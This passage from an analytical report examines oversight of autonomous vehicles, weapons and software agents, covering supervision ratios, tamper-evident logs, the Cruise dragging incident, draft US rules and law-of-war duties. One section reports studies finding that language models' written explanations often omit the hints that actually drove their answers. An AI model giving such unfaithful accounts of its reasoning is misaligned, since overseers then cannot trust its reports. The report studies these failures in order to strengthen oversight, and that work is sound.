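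Alarms often go off at the same time because machines share software, weather and enemies. If jamming affects all six machines at once, the operator reaches the last one after 10 minutes. If each machine becomes dangerous three minutes after its alarm, the operator can start on only two of them in time.

An unfamiliar failure has no standard fix. If an operator supervising six machines takes 20 minutes to understand a failure in one, the other five become overdue for attention. The operator then needs more time to remember what each was doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added such waiting times to a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, and the estimated number that one person could control fell by up to 67%, which would reduce six machines to two. The biggest cause was operators losing track of the situation.

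The only recent experiment with ships covered here had similar results. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024) had 32 people, some of them ships' navigators and some gamers, supervise one or three simulated ships. Participants monitored for 5 or 30 minutes before a problem arose, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it. They did worse with three ships, with less time to respond, and without decision-support software. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The longer wait bored people but had only a minor effect on their performance, which is more encouraging than the older research. But a real watch lasts for hours, much longer than the 30 minutes tested.

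Norway is cautiously increasing the number of ships that one person ashore may supervise. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the operator Massterly got approval for one ship per person in July 2025 and two in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026. The ships still had bridge crews aboard, so the trial is weak evidence about ships with nobody on them. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, describes a bigger step for engineering, in which one chief engineer ashore oversees three ships that have no chief engineer aboard.

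To keep the risk of a serious error low, the forty survey vehicles would have to report every 15 minutes. Each report takes 2 minutes to check, so the reports would need 80 minutes of checking every 15 minutes, and the commander would need six people working without breaks.

The Cipher Brief raises the concern that exhausted analysts will rubber-stamp the targets that Ukraine's Avengers platform finds. Reviewing 12,000 targets a week at 2 minutes each would take 400 hours, or ten people working full time. At 10 minutes each, it would take fifty people. An army can hire fifty analysts, so rubber-stamping is partly a result of staffing decisions, but extra staff will not help when a thousand targets appear in one hour.

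### Software agents that run for hours

As people gain experience with software agents, they seem to check individual steps less but still pay attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

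That looks like a sensible change from approving everything to stepping in when something seems wrong, but it works only if someone is there to step in. The longest turns in the study lasted about 45 minutes, much less than a night. Programmers can also run tests to check whether the agent's code works, while a supply officer has no equally convenient way to check a delivery plan.

Suppose an agent works overnight on a plan to restock five depots and makes 600 decisions about loads, routes and priorities. Six are seriously wrong. The officer has 20 minutes in the morning and checks 20 decisions chosen at random. The chance of missing any particular mistake is 580/600, so the chance of finding at least one is about

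1 − (580/600)^6 ≈ 0.18

or 18%. The officer would do better to run checks that cover the whole plan. Simple arithmetic can show whether any lorry is overloaded or whether the plan sends out more fuel than the depots hold. It won't show that the agent gave the field hospital too low a priority, so the officer should read those decisions first. If the agent also stops after setting the priorities and waits for approval, an early mistake will not affect the next five hours of work.

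Staff work is also hard to supervise because an agent may choose its own sources and hand tasks to other agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that this makes it harder for operators to understand the system accurately, leaves them less time to intervene and gives them more to supervise. When the US military launched its "Agent Network" in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options, it promised rigorous testing and oversight. But Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 testing practices, left the question of how to show that people can supervise such systems to future research. They warn that an operator's presence does not by itself show that there is oversight.

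A commander who receives three options from a system of agents can compare them but cannot easily see a fourth that the agents discarded. Whoever checks the options therefore has to ask what the agents left out, and someone needs enough independent knowledge to recognise a missing option.

### Do officers feel responsible when a machine helps?

Salatino and colleagues have tested how software support affects the sense of responsibility of Belgian cadets and officers. In the 2023 experiment, 31 cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack an enemy close to allied troops. If they held fire, five allies would die, while attacking might kill 10, 20 or 30. After each block of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with only basic visual help, 72 when software displayed the risk, and 59 when it recommended a decision.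 The overall fall was statistically significant, but the last step, from 72 to 59, was not.

Salatino and colleagues also measured responsibility indirectly, by asking the cadets to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to judge this time as shorter when they acted deliberately. The cadets' estimates did not change significantly with the amount of help. Perhaps they still felt that they had caused the result but thought that the software shared the blame. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, reports a similar split in people who worked alongside a virtual partner. They felt less responsible, but their brain activity showed that they tracked their own actions more closely.

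The 2025 experiment found a smaller effect. Its 36 cadets and officers rated their responsibility at 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. Having 4 seconds to decide instead of 15 lowered the rating from 73 to 71. Salatino and colleagues report that time pressure did not change how often people attacked, although they had expected it to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions.

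Machine advice probably weakens felt responsibility, but participants in these experiments did not, on average, come close to disowning the decision. However, they still pressed the button themselves, and they may feel much less responsible for something a machine does while they are asleep. Their ratings also had no consequences for them, so an officer's score of 69 in a laboratory does little to predict whether that officer would accept blame at a real inquiry.

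### The moral crumple zone

Feeling responsible is some protection against carelessness, but it can also make a person a convenient target for blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and often of its maker.

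One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had been monitoring it suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing instruments. Much of the public discussion focused on the serious mistakes they made. But the airline industry had known for years that automation leaves pilots less prepared to take over.

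Blame was divided more sharply after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had some control and could have watched the road, but Uber had given one person a monotonous job that decades of research had found people do badly.

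The danger is greater if the supervisor never had a real chance to intervene. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", reassuring others without affecting the decision. *Who is controlling whom?* warns that people who keep the final decision may become "moral scapegoats" for an AI's mistakes. It recommends reversing the roles, so that a person acts and the AI checks. This makes some sense because software does not get bored, but a person cannot take over the acting role where only the machine can go.

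Naming a supervisor is still worthwhile. Somebody has to be able to refuse a mission, ask for more staff or ground a fleet after the first accident, and people are more likely to do these things if they know they will face questions at an inquiry. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024) takes a similar view of commanders. It finds serious practical problems in holding them responsible, but not enough to abandon the idea.

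Whether it is fair to hold a supervisor accountable depends on what the supervisor could have done, and people can work out much of that before anyone is hurt. They can measure how long a check takes and how late reports arrive, and estimate how many alarms are likely to sound at once. If the results show that one officer can supervise six vehicles and the army assigns twenty, an inquiry into any harm should begin with whoever decided on that number.

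## What records allow an unseen action to be reconstructed, and who may read them?

An inquiry can find out who assigned twenty vehicles to one officer only if somebody recorded the assignment. It also needs an action record for the vehicles, meaning stored data on what each one sensed, decided and did, and under whose authority. Most machines already store some of this data to help engineers diagnose faults, but identifying who made a decision requires more than that.

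Take the uncrewed cargo aircraft that lost its satellite link at 10:10 and turned back at 10:25 towards a rescue helicopter. An ordinary flight log would hold its position, heading and speed. An investigator could draw the turn on a map from those without learning why the aircraft made it. A fuller record for 10:25 might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | What an inquiry could learn |
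|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:25:00, from a clock last checked at 10:09 | How the turn fits with radar and the helicopter's own log |
| Sensor input | No satellite signal since 10:10; no other aircraft detected | Whether the aircraft could have known about the helicopter |
| Software version | 4.2, installed on 3 May | Whether engineers had tested this version |
| Operating limits in force | Return after 15 minutes without contact; an engineer set this on 12 March | Who chose "return" |
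| Authority relied on | The duty manager's approval on Monday | Who accepted that setting for this flight |
| Options considered | None; fixed rule | Whether the software compared alternatives |
| Action | Turned onto the reverse course | What the aircraft did |

The entry for options shows that the software compared no alternatives at 10:25, so the engineer and the manager made the decision to turn back, the engineer in March and the manager on Monday. If the entry had listed four routes with a score for each, the inquiry would have to ask who designed the scoring.

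*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends that a software agent's record connect the original request to the permission it gave, the policy that applied, the tool the agent used, the data it touched, the time, and any check or handover to a person. Permission needs its own entry because a password often gives an agent access to more than anyone meant it to use. For example, a warehouse's purchasing agent may be able to cancel every order in the accounts system, and a log of successful cancellations would not show whether a manager had wanted any of them.

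### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

The best-known records for reconstructing unseen actions are the flight recorders on airliners. One recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements from the aircraft, and US rules require 88 kinds of measurement on newer airliners. Another stores the sound in the cockpit. Investigators use the measurements to work out what the aircraft did and the voices to work out what the pilots thought was happening.

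Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. It would continuously record what the robot's sensors detected and the relevant parts of its internal state. The record of internal state has to take the place of the cockpit voice recording, since a robot has no crew whose conversation could reveal what they believed.

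Records of an autonomous agent's internal state are harder to standardise than flight records. Airliners resemble one another, so regulators can list the measurements they want. Care robots, lorries and mine-survey vehicles have little in common, and a neural network's internal state may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. A designer therefore has to choose which parts of that state to save before knowing what will go wrong.

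Winfield and Jirotka also recognised that a recorder is of little use without people who can investigate impartially. Aviation has such investigators, and under international rules the sole purpose of their investigations is to prevent further accidents. Separate proceedings deal with blame, which gives airlines and crews less reason to hide mistakes. An army would find this separation harder to keep after a drone had killed civilians, because the victims' relatives would want to use the engineers' repair data as evidence in a trial.

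### How to make a log show tampering

An operator who expects an inquiry may be tempted to edit the log. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing a single character of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

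A tamper-evident log uses the function like this:

1. The agent writes its first entry and calculates the entry's hash.
2. It adds that hash to the second entry and calculates a new hash from the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. From time to time, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the operator's control.
5. After the mission, an inspector recalculates the hashes from the first entry onwards and compares the results with the copies held outside.

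In symbols, if H is the hash function, the hash of entry n is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

A simplified example shows why a later change breaks the chain. Suppose the survey vehicle must never enter water shallower than 20 metres, and it logs depths of 34, 17 and 26 metres. Each hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the new depth and keeping the last three digits, starting from zero. Someone later changes the 17, which is below the limit, to 24.

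| Entry | True depth | Hash | Depth after the edit | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 034 | 34 | 034 |
| 2 | 17 | 071 | 24 | 078 |
| 3 | 26 | 227 | 26 | 444 |

If the vehicle sent the hash 227 to a harbour authority during the mission, the authority will notice that the edited log ends in 444. With the toy hash, a forger could make the log end in 227 again by changing the third depth to 809 metres, though that depth would look odd in a strait. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a replacement entry that would produce the original hash.

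Keeping a copy of the hashes outside the log is essential, because someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash to produce a consistent forgery. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who published a scheme for time-stamping digital documents in 1991, dealt with this by putting hashes where nobody could retract them. From 1995, their company printed one each week in the classified advertisements of the New York Times.

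Hashes also suit agents with very slow links. The submerged vehicle that needed over two hours to send one photograph at 100 bits a second could send a 256-bit hash in less than three seconds. Its overseers could not learn from the hash what the vehicle had done, but they could use it to detect any later change to that part of the log.

### What an intact chain cannot prove

An intact hash chain shows that the entries before the last outside copy have not changed since the vehicle sent that copy, but the entries may have been false when they were logged. If an enemy feeds a drone false satellite signals, the drone logs the wrong position and the chain remains intact.

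The log may also omit the event because its designer didn't think to record it, a memory card failed, or someone switched off the recorder beforehand. If someone cuts off the end of a log, the remaining hash chain is still valid, so the cut won't be detected unless a hash from the missing part has already reached someone outside. A recorder that writes an entry every second, even when nothing happens, makes gaps visible, but investigators can't tell from a gap alone whether someone switched off the recorder or a connector came loose.

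Better evidence comes from a source that the agent does not control. A separate recorder with its own depth sensor would catch an error in the vehicle's main sensor, and the harbour's radar might show where the vehicle surfaced. The helicopter crew's account would do the same for the cargo aircraft. Hashing takes little computation and is worth doing, but it helps with only one kind of dishonesty, and probably not the most common kind.

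### Records that explode, fall into enemy hands or arrive too late

A weapon that explodes on its target usually destroys the data stored on board. Armies could fit a recorder that ejects before impact, like those on some military aircraft, but it would add a lot of weight and expense to a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. A drone could also send its last few camera frames by radio, but many of these drones have no radio link.

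However, much of the record can stay on the ground. Before launch, a unit can store a copy of the software, the images used to train it, the limits, the map and the names of those who approved the mission. If investigators in Zaporizhzhia had been able to read such a file, they would have needed the wreck mainly to confirm it. The file would show what people authorised the drone to do but not what the camera matched in the last second, so an army could still blame an unlawful strike on a malfunction. Requiring the army to keep test results as well would make that excuse easier to check.

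If the enemy captures a drone, its log may reveal its launch site or its unit's tactics. Encryption can prevent that even if the enemy takes the drone apart. The drone carries only a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it, while the private key needed to decrypt it stays at base. An army has good military reasons to encrypt its logs, but doing so makes it the only party that can disclose them. Investigators from the country where the drone fell cannot read them either. They could read the memory in Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it.

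Storage is rarely the obstacle. If the survey vehicle records video at 5 megabits a second for 72 hours, it collects

5,000,000 × 259,200 ≈ 1.3 trillion bits

or 162 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Sending all that at 100 bits a second would take more than 400 years. Until the vehicle surfaces, its overseers have to rely on a summary, and someone has to decide in advance what goes into it.

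The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how much a summary can leave out. In its last minutes, the aircraft automatically sent 24 short maintenance messages, from which investigators soon learned that its speed readings had been inconsistent. They didn't learn that the pilots had held the nose up while the aircraft stalled until searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later. A summary of an autonomous agent's activity should probably include what the agent did in response to a fault, since a list of faults alone can lead investigators to the wrong cause.

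### When the agent writes down its own reasons

Agents built on language models can fill in a log's "options considered" entry in fluent English. An overnight purchasing agent might write that it chose the more expensive supplier because delivery would be quicker. The stated reason may have had nothing to do with the choice, but a busy manager may be tempted to rely on it because it is the only part of the log they can read easily.

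In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where models used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained to reason in writing before it answers, mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the percentages may have changed, but the results show that a model's written reasons need to be checked against other evidence.

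An investigator can test an agent's explanation of a decision by running the decision again and changing one thing at a time. Suppose a purchasing agent says it chose the more expensive supplier for its earlier delivery date. If the agent still picks that supplier when both promise the same date, but switches when engineers remove a line of advertising from the supplier's web page, the advertising explains the choice better than the delivery date does. Rerunning the decision requires a log of the inputs, any random numbers the software used, and the exact software as it was at the time of the decision. For an agent that learns as it goes, that means saving a new copy whenever it changes.

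Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a meeting of thirty experts, that a confident narrative from an agent can encourage automation bias in its supervisor. They want explanations to accurately reflect what the system did and to be tied to someone's power to intervene. Otherwise, a log with reasons in plain English may make oversight worse, because a tired supervisor may find it reassuring and sign off without checking what the agent did.

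### An audit of 63 public documents

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents to see what people who build and study software agents disclose about control. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they asked whether a reader could see how the agent acts and what people can do about its actions.

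| Feature | What a document had to show clearly | Documents that did |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The files, programs or outside systems through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Traces | A history of events, beyond the final result | 37 |
| Checkpoint placement | A pause or review before an action with consequences | 6 |
| Independent validation | A checker separate from the agent, or one using different evidence | 4 |
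| Recovery | A way to undo, repair or compensate for an effect | 2 |
| Means of challenge | A way for a person to contest an action and get a review | 1 |

The criteria were fairly strict. Asking the same model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation, and simply retrying after an error did not count as recovery. The one clear means of challenge came from a general framework for designing AI that people can contest, which was not tied to any particular agent.

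Many more documents mentioned these things vaguely, with 40 partly covering checkpoints and 38 partly covering recovery. A typical document might promise human review without stating whether it happens before or after the agent sends the money. Thirty clearly acknowledged that agents affect people other than their users, but they seldom gave those people a way to complain.

Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability, and Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that records can become a substitute for accountability. A company that sells an agent which needs no watching still has to let someone check the agent's work. If the company provides only a log, users have to do the checking after the agent has acted, often too late to change the outcome. In Shi and DiFranzo's example, an agent that handles airline bookings may log every step of a cancellation perfectly, but the other traveller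 on the booking, who never asked for the cancellation and cannot see the log, still has no ticket.

These numbers support the argument less strongly than they appear to. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail and included only those that described some mechanism between the model and the outside world, which almost guarantees a high score for tool use. Research papers are usually written to show what an agent can do, so it is unsurprising that they don't mention refunds. The 17 other documents followed the same pattern, with 11 clear on tool use, one on checkpoints and none on recovery, but that is a small sample. One person did the main coding, and no one else checked it independently.

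Shi and DiFranzo say they measured only what the public can see, so their audit would miss excellent rollback procedures that a firm keeps in an internal manual. The audit therefore proves little to a company's own managers, but it is more useful to customers and regulators deciding whether to trust an agent, because they often have no other evidence.

### Cruise had the video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, as it did after minor collisions. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about six metres.

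The first clips Cruise's staff received ended before the dragging, but by the next morning they had a longer video that showed it. Staff met city, state and federal officials that day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later complained that it had seen only the footage up to the car's first stop, while Cruise insisted that it had played the full video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. They played it, or tried to, over internet connections that kept failing, and did not mention the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road-safety regulator.

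California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024, the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

This failure happened because the officials depended on the company to play the video for them and point out what mattered. Better recording would not have prevented it, since the video was clear and unaltered and every hash would have matched. If a rule had required the operator to deliver the complete file within a day, the officials could have watched it as often as they liked, on their own connection. They would still have needed someone with the time and skill to review it.

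The operator may not hold the whole record either. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a software agent may combine a model from one company, tools from another and data from a third. The log that would explain a mistake can therefore belong to a firm that has no dealings with the person harmed. A warehouse manager who rents such an agent should make sure the contract states who keeps which logs, for how long, and how quickly they must hand them over. EU law requires some logging, and courts can order disclosure, but both are slower than relying on terms already in the contract.

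### Access without surveillance

The full record should not be open to everyone, because an agent's log can contain patients' illnesses, employees' messages or the addresses of people who live along a delivery route. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, since the logging that makes an agent accountable may become surveillance. They suggest layered records, with access based on the reader's role and different storage periods for routine data and for evidence of an incident.

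For the rescue helicopter, the aircraft's engineers would need the sensor data and the software, and an aviation inspector would also need the approvals. The crew might need only the time, the name of the responsible operator, a reference number for the event and the address of someone obliged to reply. Shi and DiFranzo would attach that same reference number to every version, so that a simplified account for the public stays linked to the underlying data.

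The people harmed often do not know that a record exists. The family of the woman with the broken leg would have to learn that an army vehicle had hit her, find out which unit owned it, and ask for the log before the unit deleted it. If the unit keeps logs for 30 days and the family takes 60 to find the right office, the log will be gone, however detailed it was. Operators could delete routine data quickly to protect privacy, but keep everything related to a collision or a complaint.

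### The Senate's draft rules for weapons

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would require such records for autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the systems would have to keep target-selection data and logic, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of the text follows a bill that two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026), introduced two days before the committee finished.

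A related Senate bill, S. 4682, published on GovInfo, is more specific. It calls for records of the data, the decision logic and the operators' actions that are "sufficient to enable post-engagement review". This is a useful test because a record passes only if a reviewer can reach a conclusion from it. The test would be very hard to meet for a drone that has no communications link and destroys itself on impact. Either the drone's makers would have to get the data out somehow, or the Pentagon would have to decide that the data left at the launch site was sufficient.

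A repository of near misses from different units could help reveal a software fault that would look like bad luck in a single report. The supply vehicle's captain, for example, would have benefited from knowing that similar vehicles had been using footpaths elsewhere. But a repository contains only what units report, and a unit that loses sight of its vehicles for nine hours at a time will have fewer near misses to report than one that watches them. A unit with few reports might therefore look safe only because it knows less about what its vehicles did.

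Congress had still not decided on the draft in early December. A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July. The House passed its own version eight days later, with a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Both chambers wanted some kind of incident reporting, so it is more likely to survive than the rules on target records. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a joint text after Thanksgiving.

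*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill together with a stopgap budget. The negotiators had not yet released the final text. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress sits in January, it lapses and lawmakers have to start again.

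Someone also has to read the records, and the Pentagon is short of people to do it. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps teach project teams the department's guidelines, had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office doubted that the Pentagon would fill the rest. The department has more than 300 AI projects under way. Whoever runs the new repository will need a much larger staff than the division's to read all the near-miss reports.

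### Should a legislature be told within 72 hours?

A repository inside the Pentagon would still leave the military reading its own records. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes an outside reader, a legislative committee with access to classified information. A government would have to notify the committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive cyber weapon that can act without a person approving each attack and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the intended targets and the foreseeable damage to others. It would also confirm that the government had established who deployed and commanded the weapon and had weighed the expected harm against the military purpose.

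This suits weapons that nobody can watch, because the notice depends on what people knew when they approved the weapon rather than on what anyone saw it do. A committee would have a dated statement of the expected damage, so the government could not quietly revise its expectations after a disaster.

Because a government could send a bland form every time, the proposal would let the committee question, in closed session, the officials who did the review. The reasoning is that anyone can invent a paragraph about proportionality, but it is much harder to keep up the invention through an hour of follow-up questions. Nobody has tested whether this works, and it would depend on busy legislators asking the questions.

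The paper compares six existing committees to see which could receive such a notice. The notice would concern a particular operation that is about to start or already running. Five of the committees have legal access to secret material, but the laws that grant it mostly exclude information about such operations.

| Committee | Obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|
| Australia's intelligence committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
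| UK's Intelligence and Security Committee | It can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| France's intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany's intelligence oversight panel | It oversees the intelligence services and has no remit over the armed forces' cyber units |
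| India's defence committee | It has no legal right to classified briefings |
| US intelligence committees | They can be told about covert action, but operations run as military activity go elsewhere |

So at most one of the six, the American one, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for some operations. The exclusions are deliberate, as governments agreed to share secrets with legislators partly in return for a promise not to interfere with operations in progress.

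The paper's researchers did the classification themselves and checked it by having a language model read the same laws in three separate runs. All three runs also found exactly one committee that could receive the notice, but they matched the researchers' table exactly on only 53% of entries, mostly because the researchers had been more generous. A constitutional lawyer from each country might correct some details, particularly for Germany. The Australian and British provisions seem clear enough that the main finding would probably hold.

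American law already requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person, or a sensitive military cyber operation. The paper omits the cyber deadline and mentions only the quarterly briefings that cover offensive cyber operations in general. But both deadlines run from the operation, so the committees may learn of an autonomous weapon only after it has acted. The proposal would count the deadline from when the government authorises the weapon, which Congress could require without creating a new committee.

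The paper recommends Canada's approach for other countries. A Canadian minister can stop the parliamentary security committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but has to give reasons, and the committee can review the operation once it ends. Combined with a duty to hand over the authorisation at the start, such a rule would protect secrecy during an attack without making it permanent. The duty has to begin with the authorisation because, if it began only when officials had formally concluded who was in command, a government could avoid it by never reaching a conclusion.

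As drafted, the proposal covers only cyber weapons, so it would not apply to the drone in Zaporizhzhia or the army's supply vehicle. Extending it to drones would require changing which events must be reported. A committee could not read a notice for each of several hundred flights a day, but it could read one whenever an army first allowed a type of drone to choose its own targets or first sent that type into a city.

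## What does the law of war require of commanders and states that could not watch?

The law of war determines whether soldiers, and the officials who approved their weapons, acted lawfully. Most of that law is older than autonomous weapons, and much of it is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not, though many of its rules bind them as customary law.

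Suppose an army wants to destroy a fuel depot on the edge of a town, 60 kilometres behind enemy lines. Enemy lorries fill up there, and townspeople buy heating oil in the same yard. Because of jamming, the army uses a drone with no radio link. It flies for 40 minutes, searches the yard for storage tanks and dives at the first one it recognises. A lieutenant launches it at 14:00 on a colonel's orders. At 14:20 a queue forms beside one of the tanks. At 14:40 the drone hits that tank and kills eight people in the queue. The unit finds out at 19:00 from a local news site.

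### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's reviewers consider how soldiers would normally use the weapon. If soldiers cannot aim it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires, it is indiscriminate by nature and they may not use it anywhere.

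*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies this test to machines. Reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. They may not be able to do this if the weapon's software keeps learning after launch, and the ICRC thinks such a weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature.

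The depot drone does not learn in flight, so it might pass review, but that depends largely on which use the army describes to the reviewers. Anything shaped like a storage tank is almost certainly military at a fenced military tank farm, but in a town it may stand behind a petrol station or a school. If the army had the drone reviewed for tank farms and then sent it to towns, it would be relying on a review of a different mission.

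The ICRC also wants a new review whenever a modification changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. States have not agreed on which modifications meet that threshold. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States and France both list reviews of modified weapons among the unresolved issues.

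A bigger weakness of Article 36 is that each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. The families of the eight dead might never learn whether anyone reviewed the drone. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it reviews the legality of new weapons as a matter of policy, separately from the senior approval that Directive 3000.09 requires.

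### Precautions when nobody can cancel

Article 57 requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

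After 14:00 nobody could cancel the attack on the depot. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel never arose, because nothing became apparent to anyone who could act. Gunners are in the same position once they have fired a shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while 40 minutes is long enough for a queue to form. If groups of customers arrive at random, on average once every four hours, the chance that at least one arrives during the drone's flight is

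1 − exp(−40/240) ≈ 0.15

or 15%. For a shell in the air for two minutes it is less than 1%.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it or when it selects a target. The ICRC prefers activation and reads Article 57 as requiring precautions by then, since that is the last moment at which a person can make the judgements the law requires. At 14:00, the lieutenant therefore has to be satisfied that every strike the drone might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout its area and for as long as it stays active. The lieutenant must also account for any reasonably foreseeable change, and a queue at a yard that sells heating oil is easy to foresee. On this view, the attack was probably unlawful if nobody had asked when people buy their oil. The same attack at 02:00, during a curfew, might have been lawful.

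In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take a precaution either. If the army had a missile with a working video link that could reach the depot, Article 57 may have required the lieutenant to use that instead. The army would reply that jamming made a link impossible, and it might be right, because Article 57 requires only "feasible" precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. An inquiry can settle this by establishing what the army had available at 14:00, without knowing what the drone's camera picked up.

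Commanders must also take precautions when they estimate the gain from an attack. If the enemy had emptied the depot that morning, destroying it would have achieved little, and even a few deaths could have been excessive. An army that sends six drones at six depots may count the advantage of crippling the enemy's whole fuel supply only if the strikes form one concerted attack. Otherwise it must weigh each strike separately.

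A Hague convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Nobody could watch a drifting mine, so the negotiators limited how long it stayed dangerous. A timer on the depot drone would stop it from circling the town all afternoon, but it would not have saved the people in the queue, because the drone struck on schedule.

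### What did the lieutenant know at 14:00?

A breach of Article 57 makes an attack unlawful but does not necessarily make anyone a criminal, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, the accused must normally have meant to cause the harm or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have held that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.

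The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, and held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as a wilful one. So the lieutenant's guilt could depend on which court heard the case.

| What the lieutenant believed at launch | Rome Statute | Galić judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The people in the queue were the real target | Guilty | Guilty |
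| The queue would be there, and the deaths would be clearly excessive | Guilty | Guilty |
| People might well be there, but checking was a nuisance | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| The yard would be empty, though one enquiry would have shown otherwise | Not guilty | Not guilty |

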